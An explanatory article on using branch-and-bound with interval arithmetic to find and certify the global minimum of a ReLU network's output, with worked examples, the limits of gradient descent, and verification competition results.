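# Branch-and-bound search for the global minimum of a neural network's output

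## The lowest output of a network over a box of inputs

Branch-and-bound is a search method from mathematical optimisation. It can find the lowest value that a neural network's output takes over a bounded set of inputs, and prove that no input in the set gives a value lower by more than a chosen tolerance. The proof is the method's main appeal, because engineers usually check a network by running it on test inputs, which proves nothing about the inputs they didn't test. If the inputs are real numbers, infinitely many remain untested.

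*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) describes an aircraft collision avoidance system in which a network reads sensor measurements and scores five horizontal manoeuvres. The system then picks the manoeuvre with the lowest score. Suppose an intruding aircraft can fly at any speed from 0 to 500 mph, an example range from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018). A designer wants to know that no speed in that range, at any distance and angle within stated limits, makes the system pick a wrong turn. This is true if the wrong turn's score minus the lowest of the other scores has a positive minimum over all those inputs.

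### A trained network as a function of its input

A feed-forward network sends its input x through layers in order. Layer i multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function to every entry:

z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i), with z_0 = x.

The activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each entry of a layer is called a neuron. A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive, and it then outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. The last layer normally has no ReLU, so its outputs can be positive or negative.

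Training adjusts a network's weights and biases to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs on a collection of examples are from the right ones. Minimising over inputs holds the weights and biases fixed and varies the input x. After training, the network "is merely a function", as *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) puts it, and one can ask for its minimum as for any other function. Training can stop at weights that work well, without a proof that no better ones exist, but a claim about every input in a set is false if a single input violates it.

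When the set of active neurons in a ReLU network is fixed, each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, so the whole network is a single affine map, f(x) = Tx + t. Huchette and colleagues call the set of inputs that share the same active neurons a linear region. Each region is a polyhedron, a set with flat sides, and the formulas of neighbouring regions agree where the regions meet. The function f is therefore continuous and piecewise linear.

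Conversely, ReLU networks can exactly compute every continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces. One conjecture held that some such functions of n inputs need about log₂(n+1) hidden layers. A group that included Brunck and Hertrich disproved it, and Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) then proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers always suffice. The theorem doesn't limit the number of neurons in those layers, so it doesn't guarantee a small network. It does mean that even a shallow network's output can have any number of separate local minima.

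A linear function on a bounded polyhedron has its lowest value at a corner, so one could minimise the network over each of its flat pieces separately and keep the lowest result. But there can be a great many pieces. In their survey, Huchette and colleagues build a network with one input and four neurons per layer in which every extra layer multiplies the number of pieces by four, so ten layers, with 40 neurons in all, give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 pieces. That network is designed to have many pieces. For networks with typical random starting weights, the survey reports that the average number of pieces along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. But most inputs have many dimensions, the number of pieces can rise steeply with them, and the general problem is NP-hard.

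### Boxes, minima and bounds

A box is a set of inputs in which each coordinate lies between a lower and an upper limit, l_j ≤ x_j ≤ u_j. With one coordinate it is an interval, and with two it is a rectangle. In many practical questions, the inputs of interest already form a box. For example, each sensor reading may lie within its own range, or every pixel of an image may be within ε of its value in a given photograph.

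The global minimum of f over a box is the lowest output anywhere in the box. At a local minimum, no nearby input gives a lower output, though a distant one might.

The global minimum is unknown when a search starts, so the search uses upper and lower bounds on it. An upper bound is a value that the global minimum cannot exceed. The network's output at any input in the box is an upper bound, so a single evaluation is enough to find one. A lower bound is a value at or below every output in the box. Evaluations alone cannot establish a lower bound, however many there are, because it must also hold for the untested inputs. Establishing one requires an argument based on the formula for f. When the two bounds are close together, the global minimum is known approximately because it lies between them.

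### From a property to the sign of a minimum

An image classifier outputs one score per class. To verify it around a photograph whose correct class is i, we check that class i scores highest for every image in a box around the photograph. For a single rival class k, this means checking that y_i − y_k > 0, where y_i and y_k are the scores of the two classes. The difference is a linear function of the scores, so one more linear layer can compute it, with weight +1 on y_i, −1 on y_k and 0 on everything else. The enlarged network has one output, and class i scores higher than class k throughout the box exactly when the global minimum of that output is positive.

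Bunel and colleagues give a general method, which encodes a property of the form cᵀy ≥ b as a final linear layer with weights c and bias −b. If the global minimum of the new output is positive, the property holds for every input in the box, and the minimum is the margin by which it holds. If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample, and running it through the network confirms the failure. If the minimum is exactly zero, cᵀy ≥ b holds for every input in the box but cᵀy > b does not.

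For a classifier with ten classes, one can either minimise the difference between the chosen class's score and each of the other nine scores separately, or minimise the smallest of the nine differences in a single run. The smallest difference is minus the largest of their negatives. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) gives the identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, so the combined network still contains only linear layers and ReLUs. Many classifiers also end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and is not piecewise linear. One can drop it here because it never changes which score is largest.

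If only the sign of the minimum matters, the search can stop before finding the exact value. A lower bound above 0 proves the property, and a single input with a negative output refutes it.

The same reduction applies well beyond classifiers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a leading verification program, observes that many specifications for controllers depend only on the sign of one expression over a box. Some conditions apply only to part of a box, for instance "if the state x is within distance 1 of the origin, then g(x) ≤ 0". To prove this condition, it is enough to show that the larger of ‖x‖ − 1 and −g(x) is positive throughout a box that contains the region. States outside the region make the first expression positive, so g has to be negative only at states inside it.

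Huchette and colleagues caution that a network fitted to data about another process, such as a chemical plant, can fit well on average but poorly at an extreme point. Minimisation selects extreme points, so the proved minimum is correct for the network but may be a bad estimate for the plant. When the network itself makes the decisions, as in the aircraft system, the network's own minimum is the one needed.

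### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has one input, one hidden layer of four neurons and one output:

f(x) = 2 − ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x−1) − 3 ReLU(x−2) + 4 ReLU(x−3), for x in [0, 4].

In layer form, every hidden neuron has weight 1, and the biases are 0, −1, −2 and −3. The output layer has weights −1, 2, −3 and 4 and bias 2. As x increases, the neurons become active at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each adds its output weight to the slope. The slope is therefore −1, then +1, then −2, then +2.

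| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f(x) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

At x = 3, for example, the sum is 2 − 3 + 4 − 3 + 0 = 0. The function has a local minimum of 1 at x = 1 and its global minimum of 0 at x = 3, and it rises to 2 between them. The first neuron is active throughout the box except at the end point x = 0. The other three can each be active or inactive, but only four of the eight possible combinations occur.

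The property "the output is always at least −1" becomes the function f(x) + 1, whose global minimum is 1, so the property holds with a margin of 1. The property "the output is always at least 0.5" becomes f(x) − 0.5, whose global minimum is −0.5, so the property fails, and x = 3 is a counterexample. Testing only inputs between 0 and 2 would not have revealed the failure, because no output in that range is below 1.

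### Interval arithmetic

With four neurons, one can read the minimum off a table. Larger networks require a procedure for computing a lower bound. The simplest is interval arithmetic, called interval bound propagation in this field, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time.

Suppose the vector entering a linear layer lies between l and u, entry by entry. Write W₊ for the weight matrix with its negative entries replaced by 0, and W₋ for the matrix with its positive entries replaced by 0. Then the layer's output lies between

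lower limit = W₊ l + W₋ u + b

upper limit = W₊ u + W₋ l + b.

A weight gives its smallest product at the lower end of its input's range if it is positive and at the upper end if it is negative. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u). The whole calculation takes about as much computation as four ordinary evaluations of the network, according to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022).

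For the example network on [0, 4], the inputs to the hidden neurons lie in [0, 4], [−1, 3], [−2, 2] and [−3, 1]. After the ReLUs the ranges are [0, 4], [0, 3], [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The output layer then gives

lower limit = 2 − 1·4 + 2·0 − 3·2 + 4·0 = −8

upper limit = 2 − 1·0 + 2·3 − 3·0 + 4·1 = 12.

Both limits are valid but far from the true range of 0 to 2. The output is always at least −1, but a lower bound of −8 is too low to prove it. We can see why the bound is so low by looking at where each term reaches its lowest value.

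| Term | Lowest value on [0, 4] | Inputs that give it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −ReLU(x) | −4 | x = 4 |
| 2 ReLU(x−1) | 0 | x ≤ 1 |
| −3 ReLU(x−2) | −6 | x = 4 |
| 4 ReLU(x−3) | 0 | x ≤ 3 |

x cannot both equal 4 and be at most 1. Interval arithmetic keeps a range for each term but ignores that all four terms depend on the same x, so in effect it lets x take a different value in each one. This is usually called the dependency problem. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a stark example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1].

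Wang and colleagues give an example with two inputs, a distance x in [4, 6] and an angle y in [1, 5]. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, the other computes x + y, and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. Interval arithmetic bounds the output by [0, 22]. An output of 22 is impossible because the first neuron would have to be at its maximum of 27, where x = 6 and y = 5, while the second was at its minimum of 5, where x = 4 and y = 1. The output simplifies to x + 2y, so its true range is [6, 16]. If the steering angle must be at most 20 for safety, the network meets the requirement, but the interval bound is too loose to prove it.

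The excess tends to grow with depth because each layer starts from the inflated ranges of the layer before (*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, 2026).

Training networks to have tight interval bounds helps in practice, but there are proved limits to it. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers points on a line, two units apart, with alternating labels +1 and −1. A network should output the right label at each point and keep the right sign within a distance α of it. Networks with one hidden layer can always do this, but once there are at least 2/α + 5 points (rounding 2/α up), interval arithmetic cannot prove it for any such network. With α = 0.5, nine points are enough. The function has to zigzag, much as the example network does, and a zigzag built from ReLUs needs large terms of opposite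 sign that nearly cancel, which interval arithmetic does not take into account.

The theorem concerns a single pass over the full interval around each point, but narrower boxes give better bounds. In the steering example, splitting the angle range at y = 3 and bounding the two halves separately shrinks the combined output range from [0, 22] to [2, 20], which is just enough to prove the requirement. Wang and colleagues also prove that finitely many halvings can bring the computed range as close to the true one as desired. In the example network, only the first hidden neuron can have a nonzero output on the box [0, 1], so nothing is left to cancel and the interval lower bound equals the true minimum there, 1.

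## Why gradient descent cannot certify a global minimum

Interval arithmetic gave the example network a lower bound of −8, although its true minimum is 0. Such loose bounds are still needed because gradient descent supplies only an upper bound on the minimum. Training uses gradient descent to minimise functions of millions of variables, but it also works on a network's inputs, and most verification programs use it.

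### What gradient descent returns

The gradient ∇f(x) lists the slope of f with respect to each input coordinate. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes slopes during training, finds the whole list for about the cost of a few evaluations. Gradient descent then takes repeated steps downhill:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η ∇f(x_t),

where η is a positive step size. In training, where the function is a loss averaged over many examples, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) saves work by estimating the slope of that average from a small random batch of examples at each step. When the input varies instead of the weights, there are no examples to sample, so randomness enters mainly through the starting points.

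Projected gradient descent (PGD) keeps the search inside the box. If a step takes a coordinate out of its range, PGD moves it back to the nearest limit, so x_j becomes min(u_j, max(l_j, x_j)). A common variant uses only the sign of each slope and moves every coordinate by the same amount. After a set number of steps, PGD returns the input with the lowest output found, which is an upper bound on the global minimum.

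Here are three runs on the example network, whose slopes on the four unit intervals from 0 to 4 are −1, +1, −2 and +2.

| Start | Inputs visited with η = 0.1 | Where shrinking steps settle | Output there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.35, 0.45, …, 0.95, 1.05, 0.95, … | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2.7, 2.9, 3.1, 2.9, … | 3 | 0 |

The first run never moves because common software sets the slope of a ReLU to 0 when its input is exactly 0. All four neurons therefore have slope 0 at x = 0, so the gradient is 0, even though the output there is the highest in the box. Every other start up to x = 2 leads to the local minimum at x = 1, as long as the step size is below 1. Only starts to the right of x = 2 lead to the global minimum.

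The function's behaviour near x = 1 does not show that a lower output exists elsewhere. The slope is −1 just to the left and +1 just to the right, so every small move raises the output. The same is true at x = 3, where the slopes are −2 and +2. On a smooth function, the gradient is 0 at both local and global minima. The output is 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 3, but recognising that 1 is too high requires already knowing that 0 is possible.

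Bunel and colleagues reject SGD for verification because it cannot guarantee that a minimum is global. PGD has the same weakness. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as heuristic and inherently local, and notes that it often gets stuck in poor local minima far from the global one.

### Two networks with the same outputs and slopes

One might hope to fix this with more starting points or a cleverer choice of steps. A short construction shows that no finite number of evaluations is enough. It uses a function made of three ReLU neurons:

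notch(x) = (h/d) [ReLU(x−a) − 2 ReLU(x−a−d) + ReLU(x−a−2d)].

This function is 0 up to x = a, rises in a straight line to h at x = a + d, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = a + 2d and stays there. Subtracting it from f cuts a V-shaped notch of depth h and width 2d into the graph and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose an engineer evaluates the example network at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 4, and records the output and slope at all 41 inputs. The lowest output is 0, at x = 3. Subtracting the notch with a = 3.91, d = 0.04 and h = 3 changes none of the recorded outputs or slopes, because the notch lies strictly between the tested inputs 3.9 and 4. But it lowers the output at x = 3.95 from 1.9 to −1.1. The property "the output is always at least −1" therefore holds for the original network but not for the new one, which has only three more neurons.

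The same construction works with many input coordinates. Finitely many tested points take finitely many values of the first coordinate, so there is always a gap in which to place the notch. The notch then forms a trench across the whole box. The construction also works with extra layers. A ReLU passes a nonnegative number on unchanged, so one additional neuron per layer can carry the notch to the output.

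Gradient descent chooses each new input from the outputs and slopes it has already computed. If two networks have the same outputs and slopes at the inputs it visits, it follows the same path on both and returns the same answer. With random starts, this is true whenever the random numbers are the same. If the networks' global minima differ, the answer is wrong for at least one of them. The same argument applies to any method that learns about f only from outputs and slopes at finitely many inputs, including random testing, evolutionary search and every variant of PGD.

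A method that uses the weights can detect the three extra neurons, which have output weights −75, +150 and −75. Interval arithmetic is one such method. Its lower bound is valid but loose for both networks, and falls from −8 on the original to −15.5 on the new one.

### What a limit on the slope would buy

The notch gives the new network slopes of up to 77, while the original network's slope never exceeds 2 in either direction. Evaluations would yield a lower bound if they were combined with a proven limit on the slope.

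This is easy on the example network. Dividing [0, 4] into 400 intervals of width 0.01 and evaluating f at each midpoint puts every x within 0.005 of a tested input. Since the slopes of f are at most 2, the output can fall by at most 0.01 over that distance. The lowest tested output is 0.01, at x = 2.995 and x = 3.005, so the global minimum lies between 0 and 0.01.

The limit has to be derived from the weights, though, and a simple derivation gives a looser one. Adding the absolute values of the output weights gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. Like interval arithmetic, this method ignores the cancellation between positive and negative terms. With a limit of 10, the same accuracy takes 2,000 evaluations.

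The larger cost comes from the number of inputs. Let f be a function of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and suppose that its output changes by at most L times the largest change in any coordinate. Such a function is called Lipschitz with constant L. A classical result in optimisation says that guaranteeing an error below e then takes about (L/2e)ⁿ evaluations in the worst case. The argument resembles the one with the notch:

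1. Let m be L/2e, rounded down to a whole number, and cut the box into mⁿ equal cubes with sides of length 1/m.
2. Suppose every evaluation so far has returned 0. After fewer than mⁿ evaluations, at least one cube contains no tested input.
3. The function may be 0 everywhere. But it may also have a dip in the untested cube, shaped like an upside-down pyramid, that falls from 0 at the faces to −L/2m at the centre. The slope limit allows this, because the centre is 1/2m away from the faces.
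4. The dip is at least e deep, since m is at most L/2e. The evaluations are consistent with both functions, so they cannot guarantee an error below e.

With L = 2, e = 0.01 and five inputs, m is 100 and the count is 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ evaluations. Ten inputs need 10²⁰ evaluations, which would take over 3,000 years at a billion per second. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels needs 10¹⁵⁶⁸.

Slopes don't reduce these numbers, because they are also 0 everywhere outside the cube that contains the dip. Choosing inputs at random doesn't help much either. If the dip is equally likely to be in any of the 10¹⁰ cubes, a billion evaluations find it with probability at most 10%.

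The bound concerns the hardest function with a given slope limit, and many networks are easier. But outputs and slopes at tested inputs can't show whether a particular network is one of them. The dip is also continuous and piecewise linear, so a ReLU network could contain it.

### Restarts, convexity and known floors

In practice, engineers run PGD from many random starts. If runs reach the global minimum from a share p of the box, then k independent starts all miss it with probability (1−p)ᵏ. On the original example network, p is 1/2, so ten starts all miss with probability about 0.1%. On the network with the notch, runs with small enough steps reach the new minimum only if they start between 3.91 and 4, so p is 0.09/4, or about 2%, and 100 starts still all miss with probability 10%. A narrower notch closer to the edge can make p arbitrarily small.

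The formula can't give the probability of a miss for a real network, because p is unknown. If 100 random starts all end at the same output, we can say with 95% confidence that less than 3% of starts lead to a lower one. But this doesn't limit how low the output from those starts could be, and a single bad input is enough to violate a safety property.

Some functions do allow gradient descent to certify its answer. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangents:

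f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) for every y.

The slope at one point therefore gives a lower bound over the entire box. For example, the function g(x) = 2 − x + 2 ReLU(x−1) is convex and agrees with the example network up to x = 2. A descent that alternates between x = 0.95 and x = 1.05 finds the tangents 2 − x and x. The larger of these is never below 1, so these two evaluations prove that g is never below 1. Since g(1) = 1, the global minimum is exactly 1.

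The example network has the same outputs and slopes as g at 0.95 and 1.05, but the conclusion is false for the network because f(3) = 0 is far below the tangent value of 3. The two evaluations prove the conclusion for g only because we also know from its formula that g is convex. A ReLU network is guaranteed to be convex if no weight after the first layer is negative, but ordinary training produces negative weights throughout the network.

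SGD often drives a training loss almost to zero, and we can tell that the result is close to the global minimum because the usual losses, such as squared error, can't be negative. A loss of 0.003 is therefore at most 0.003 above the lowest possible value. SGD finds only the upper bound here, since the lower bound of zero follows from the formula for the loss. The difference between two class scores has no such built-in lower bound, so one has to come from an analysis of the network.

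### Counterexamples that PGD misses

The notch is an artificial example, and on ordinary problems PGD does find most counterexamples. The evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run verification programs on shared sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that runs PGD and, if that finds no counterexample, computes lower bounds once without splitting. In the competition's main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, against 1,182 for the best program, alpha-beta-CROWN. On a set of sentence classifiers, it found all 662 that alpha-beta-CROWN found.

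To catch faulty verifiers, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, set out to build networks with planted counterexamples that gradient descent would miss. When a program reports a proof and nobody can find a counterexample, others can't easily tell whether the proof is valid. A planted counterexample shows that the proof is wrong, provided that the program's own preliminary attack doesn't find that counterexample first.

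They started with random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 coordinates, gave each a random label, and drew a box around it that extended 0.2 or 0.5 in every direction. For half of the inputs they picked a point near a corner of the box to serve as the counterexample. They then trained each network on the sum of two losses:

- The first loss raises the wrong label's score above the right one at the chosen point, but has no further effect once the lead reaches 0.01. Larger leads made the point easier for attacks to find.
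- The second loss is adversarial training. PGD, with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, searches each box for inputs that the network gets wrong, and training corrects the network on them. Zhou and colleagues also kept the inputs from the last 300 rounds, because training only on the newest ones tended to undo earlier corrections.

Finally, they attacked the finished networks with PGD at a much higher setting (1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each) and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. If any of these attacks found a counterexample in a planted counterexample's box, they discarded the planted one. This left 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks.

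The surviving counterexamples occupy very small regions. In one network with 25 inputs and boxes extending 0.5 in each direction, the nearest correctly classified input was on average 0.00026 away from the counterexample. A cube that extends 0.00026 in each direction fills about 10⁻⁸² of such a box. The set of starting points from which PGD would reach the region may be far larger than the region itself, but none of the 1,000 restarts began in that set.

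The competition has adopted versions of this benchmark. In the 2025 version every problem had a counterexample, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), so any reported proof probably meant a bug. The 2026 version has 60 problems on two new networks, and some of them do satisfy their property. Ladner and colleagues credited these correct answers:

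| Program | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 14 | 45 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 |

SuperSimple's PGD found none of the 45 known counterexamples. An engineer who took the failure to find a counterexample as evidence of safety would have been wrong on three quarters of the problems. SuperSimple avoids this mistake by reporting a proof only when its lower bounds establish one, and otherwise returning "unknown".

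It is less clear how the successful programs found the counterexamples that SuperSimple missed. Their teams describe alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck as combining bound propagation with branch-and-bound, but don't identify which step found these inputs. Alpha-beta-CROWN took between 20 and 113 seconds on each problem with a counterexample, and typically under a second on those where it proved the property. The longer times suggest a long search after the quick checks had failed, but this could just as easily have been a longer attack as a search by splitting.

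The n2v result is another reason not to read too much into SuperSimple's failure to find any counterexamples. n2v found 14, and its developers list PGD as its method for finding them. The benchmark is hard for PGD, but how hard it is probably depends on the settings and the time allowed.

### Correct answers without proofs

SuperSimple draws no conclusion from a failed attack, but SobolBox, another entry in the 2026 competition, infers safety from a failed search. It first spreads test inputs evenly through the box using a Sobol sequence, a list of points designed to leave no large gaps. It then improves the most promising ones with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate inputs towards the best ones found so far, and with L-BFGS-B, a local descent method that stays within the box. SobolBox uses the lowest and highest outputs found as its estimate of the network's output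 range, and reports that the property holds if no value in that range violates it.

The estimate comes from outputs the network produces, so it always lies inside the true range and may be too narrow, whereas interval arithmetic can give a range that is too wide. SobolBox's developer acknowledges this, calling its reports of safety "high-confidence but unsound".

SobolBox nevertheless has a good record. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 problems on five-input networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Three other programs solved all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. SobolBox reported that the property held in 115 cases and received no penalty. Every violated property in this set has a known counterexample, so a wrong report would have been penalized, and all 115 must be correct. SobolBox also matched the top score on two other benchmarks.

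On the cGAN benchmark, where networks generate a camera image and then estimate a distance from it, SobolBox gave 19 correct answers out of 21 and was penalized for the other two. Each correct answer earned 10 points and each incorrect one lost 150, so its total was −110. The competition's table combines wrong answers with missing counterexamples, so it's unclear which these two were.

SobolBox also received credit for nine reports of safety on cGAN, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved only eight properties. SobolBox therefore earned full points for at least one property that alpha-beta-CROWN could not prove. The scoring rules allow this because the organisers generally don't know the true answers. If programs disagree, any program that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. If none does, the report of safety counts as correct.

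SobolBox's 115 answers on ACAS Xu are known to be correct only because other programs proved them. On a new network without such proofs, the same kind of answer would show only that one search had failed. SobolBox did not enter the 2026 SoundnessBench, where failed searches were common and usually misleading.

Skipping the proof was no faster on ACAS Xu. On the first problem in the set, SobolBox took 69 seconds to report that the property held, without proving it. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved it in 2.4 seconds on different hardware of equal cost.

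## The branch-and-bound loop, line by line

Branch-and-bound combines a search for low outputs, such as SobolBox's, with interval arithmetic. The search gives an upper bound on the global minimum but cannot prove that no lower output exists. Interval arithmetic proves a lower bound for each box of inputs, but a single pass often gives one too loose to be useful. While the upper and lower bounds are too far apart, the algorithm splits a box into smaller ones, where the lower bounds are usually tighter, and repeats both steps.

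### The algorithm

The pseudocode below is adapted from Bunel and colleagues. Here f is the network's output, ε is the tolerance, x* is the incumbent, and U and L are the global upper and lower bounds.

```
 1  x* ← any input in the whole box;  U ← f(x*)
 2  L ← a proved lower bound for the whole box
 3  list ← [(whole box, L)]
 4  while U − L > ε:
 5      take one box off the list
 6      split it into smaller boxes
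 7      for each smaller box B:
 8          x ← any input in B;  ℓ ← a proved lower bound for B
 9          if f(x) < U:
10              x* ← x;  U ← f(x)
11              delete every box on the list with lower bound ≥ U
12          if ℓ < U:  add (B, ℓ) to the list
13      L ← smallest lower bound on the list, or U if the list is empty
14  return x*, U and L
```

Lines 1 to 3 set up a list that contains only the whole input box. For the example network on [0, 4], evaluating the midpoint x = 2 gives U = 2, and interval arithmetic gives L = −8. If the gap were already within the tolerance, the loop would never start.

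The algorithm may take any box in line 5 and split it in any way in line 6, as long as the parts together cover the box. These choices affect the speed of the search but not the validity of its bounds. Most of the computation happens in line 8. The input x can come from anywhere, even a guess, but the lower bound ℓ needs a proof.

The algorithm prunes boxes in two places. When it finds a better incumbent, it deletes the boxes on the list that can no longer contain anything better (line 11). It also does not add a new box if its lower bound is already too high (line 12). A good input found in one corner of the input set can therefore eliminate boxes far away from it.

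The original pseudocode differs in three ways. It starts with U = ∞ and L = −∞, splits the input box without bounding it first, and returns only U, although a user also needs L to know how accurate the answer is. In their lecture notes *Branch and Bound Methods*, Boyd, Ghosh and Magnani (2003) bound the whole box first, as above, which occasionally settles the problem without any splitting.

The third difference is in how an empty list is handled. The original sets L to the smallest lower bound on the list but does not cover the case where no boxes are left. Under the usual convention, the minimum of an empty set is +∞, so the loop would stop with the correct U but an invalid lower bound. When the list is empty, the algorithm has proved that no discarded box has an output below U, so L should equal U, and the incumbent is an exact global minimum.

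*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) gives a later version of the algorithm that replaces "domain" with "problem" throughout. The pieces on the list can then be sets other than boxes, such as the set of inputs for which a particular neuron is active, and the loop stays the same.

### Origins

The method is much older than its use on neural networks. Cook (2012) traces its components to a 1957 paper by Harry Markowitz and Alan Manne, who described them explicitly but left users to decide how to combine them. Doig and Land (1960) turned them into an algorithm in *An Automatic Method of Solving Discrete Programming Problems*. They had been working on a refinery planning problem in which some quantities had to be whole numbers. They had no access to a computer, so they agreed with the company to set the problem aside and develop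 a general method.

Without the whole-number requirement, a linear program with whole-number variables becomes an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve. Its minimum is a lower bound on the original problem's minimum, because removing a requirement can't raise the minimum. The algorithm then branches on the whole-number values that one of the variables can take. According to *A seminal contribution of Ailsa Land and Alison Doig Harcourt* (2023), this is still the only available approach to general linear programs with whole-number variables. Minimising a ReLU network's output over a box is one of these problems, with a variable for each neuron that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't.

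Branch-and-bound was extended early on from whole numbers to continuous inputs. Lawler and Wood's 1966 survey, *Branch-and-Bound Methods*, already lists minimising nonconvex functions among the applications. In the 1970s Stig Skelboe used this kind of search to compute the range of a function with interval arithmetic, and Ramon Moore developed it into a method for global optimisation. In *Termination criteria in the Moore-Skelboe Algorithm for Global Optimization by Interval Arithmetic*, van Emden and Moa study several variants for functions with an unknown and possibly large number of local minima. A ReLU network is such a function, and the run on the example network below is close to what Moore and Skelboe intended.

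### Why the bounds are always valid

Let f* be the global minimum. Whenever the algorithm reaches line 4, L ≤ f* ≤ U. The proof has three steps.

1. **The incumbent's value never rises.** U changes only in line 10, and only to a lower value. It is always the output at an actual input, so f* ≤ U.
2. **Pruning never loses a better input.** The list initially covers the whole input box, and splitting a box loses nothing because the parts cover it. An input therefore disappears from the list only when the algorithm discards a box that contains it. At that moment the box's lower bound was at least U, so the output at that input is at least U too. Since U can only have fallen since then, the input is still no better than the incumbent.
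3. **The smallest lower bound on the list is valid for the whole input box.** Take any input x. If x is in a box on the list, f(x) is at least that box's lower bound, which is at least L. If x is in a discarded box, f(x) ≥ U by step 2. Lines 11 and 12 keep only boxes with lower bounds below U, so L < U, or L = U if the list is empty. Either way, f(x) ≥ L.

The proof doesn't depend on how tight the lower bounds are, how the algorithm finds its inputs, or which box it splits next. Liu and colleagues call a verification method sound if a property holds whenever the method reports that it does. Branch-and-bound is sound as long as each lower bound is valid and the computer does the arithmetic correctly.

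The proof also holds at every pass through the loop, so an interrupted search still gives valid bounds on the minimum. In an example from a set of lecture slides by Boyd, also titled *Branch and Bound Methods*, the task was to satisfy 400 linear inequalities in 200 variables with as few nonzero variables as possible. Boyd stopped the search after 10,000 iterations and 50 hours, with the minimum proved to be between 135 and 179, still a wide range.

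Step 2 allows the algorithm to discard a box whose lower bound equals U. Such a box may contain another input as good as the incumbent, but not a better one. COIN-OR's solver manual, *Branch and Bound*, also discards these boxes. Boyd and colleagues discard a box only if its lower bound is strictly above U, so every input that attains the minimum stays on the list. We should use their rule if we want all the minimising inputs, but it takes more computation.

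The proof doesn't rule out a fall in L. Interval arithmetic never gives part of a box a lower bound below that of the whole box, but some other methods can. The bound for the larger box also holds for each of its parts, so the algorithm can prevent a fall in L by keeping whichever bound is higher. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022), a branch-and-bound method for neural networks that control physical systems, does this for every box.

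### A complete run on the example network

The example network has its global minimum of 0 at x = 3. This run on [0, 4] uses the simplest choice at each step. It evaluates the network at the midpoint of each box, computes the lower bound by interval arithmetic and splits boxes in half. It works breadth-first, processing all boxes of one width before moving on to the next, and checks the gap against a tolerance of 0.1 after each level.

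On a box [a, b], the network's interval lower bound is

ℓ = 2 − ReLU(b) + 2 ReLU(a−1) − 3 ReLU(b−2) + 4 ReLU(a−3).

These are the first nine boxes, which make up levels 0 to 3:

| Level | Box | Lower bound | Output at midpoint | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | [0, 4] | 2 − 4 + 0 − 6 + 0 = −8 | f(2) = 2 | split |
| 1 | [0, 2] | 2 − 2 + 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 | f(1) = 1 | pruned |
| 1 | [2, 4] | 2 − 4 + 2 − 6 + 0 = −6 | f(3) = 0 | split |
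| 2 | [2, 3] | 2 − 3 + 2 − 3 + 0 = −2 | f(2.5) = 1 | split |
| 2 | [3, 4] | 2 − 4 + 4 − 6 + 0 = −4 | f(3.5) = 1 | split |
| 3 | [2, 2.5] | 2 − 2.5 + 2 − 1.5 + 0 = 0 | f(2.25) = 1.5 | pruned |
| 3 | [2.5, 3] | 2 − 3 + 3 − 3 + 0 = −1 | f(2.75) = 0.5 | split |
| 3 | [3, 3.5] | 2 − 3.5 + 4 − 4.5 + 0 = −2 | f(3.25) = 0.5 | split |
| 3 | [3.5, 4] | 2 − 4 + 5 − 6 + 2 = −1 | f(3.75) = 1.5 | split |

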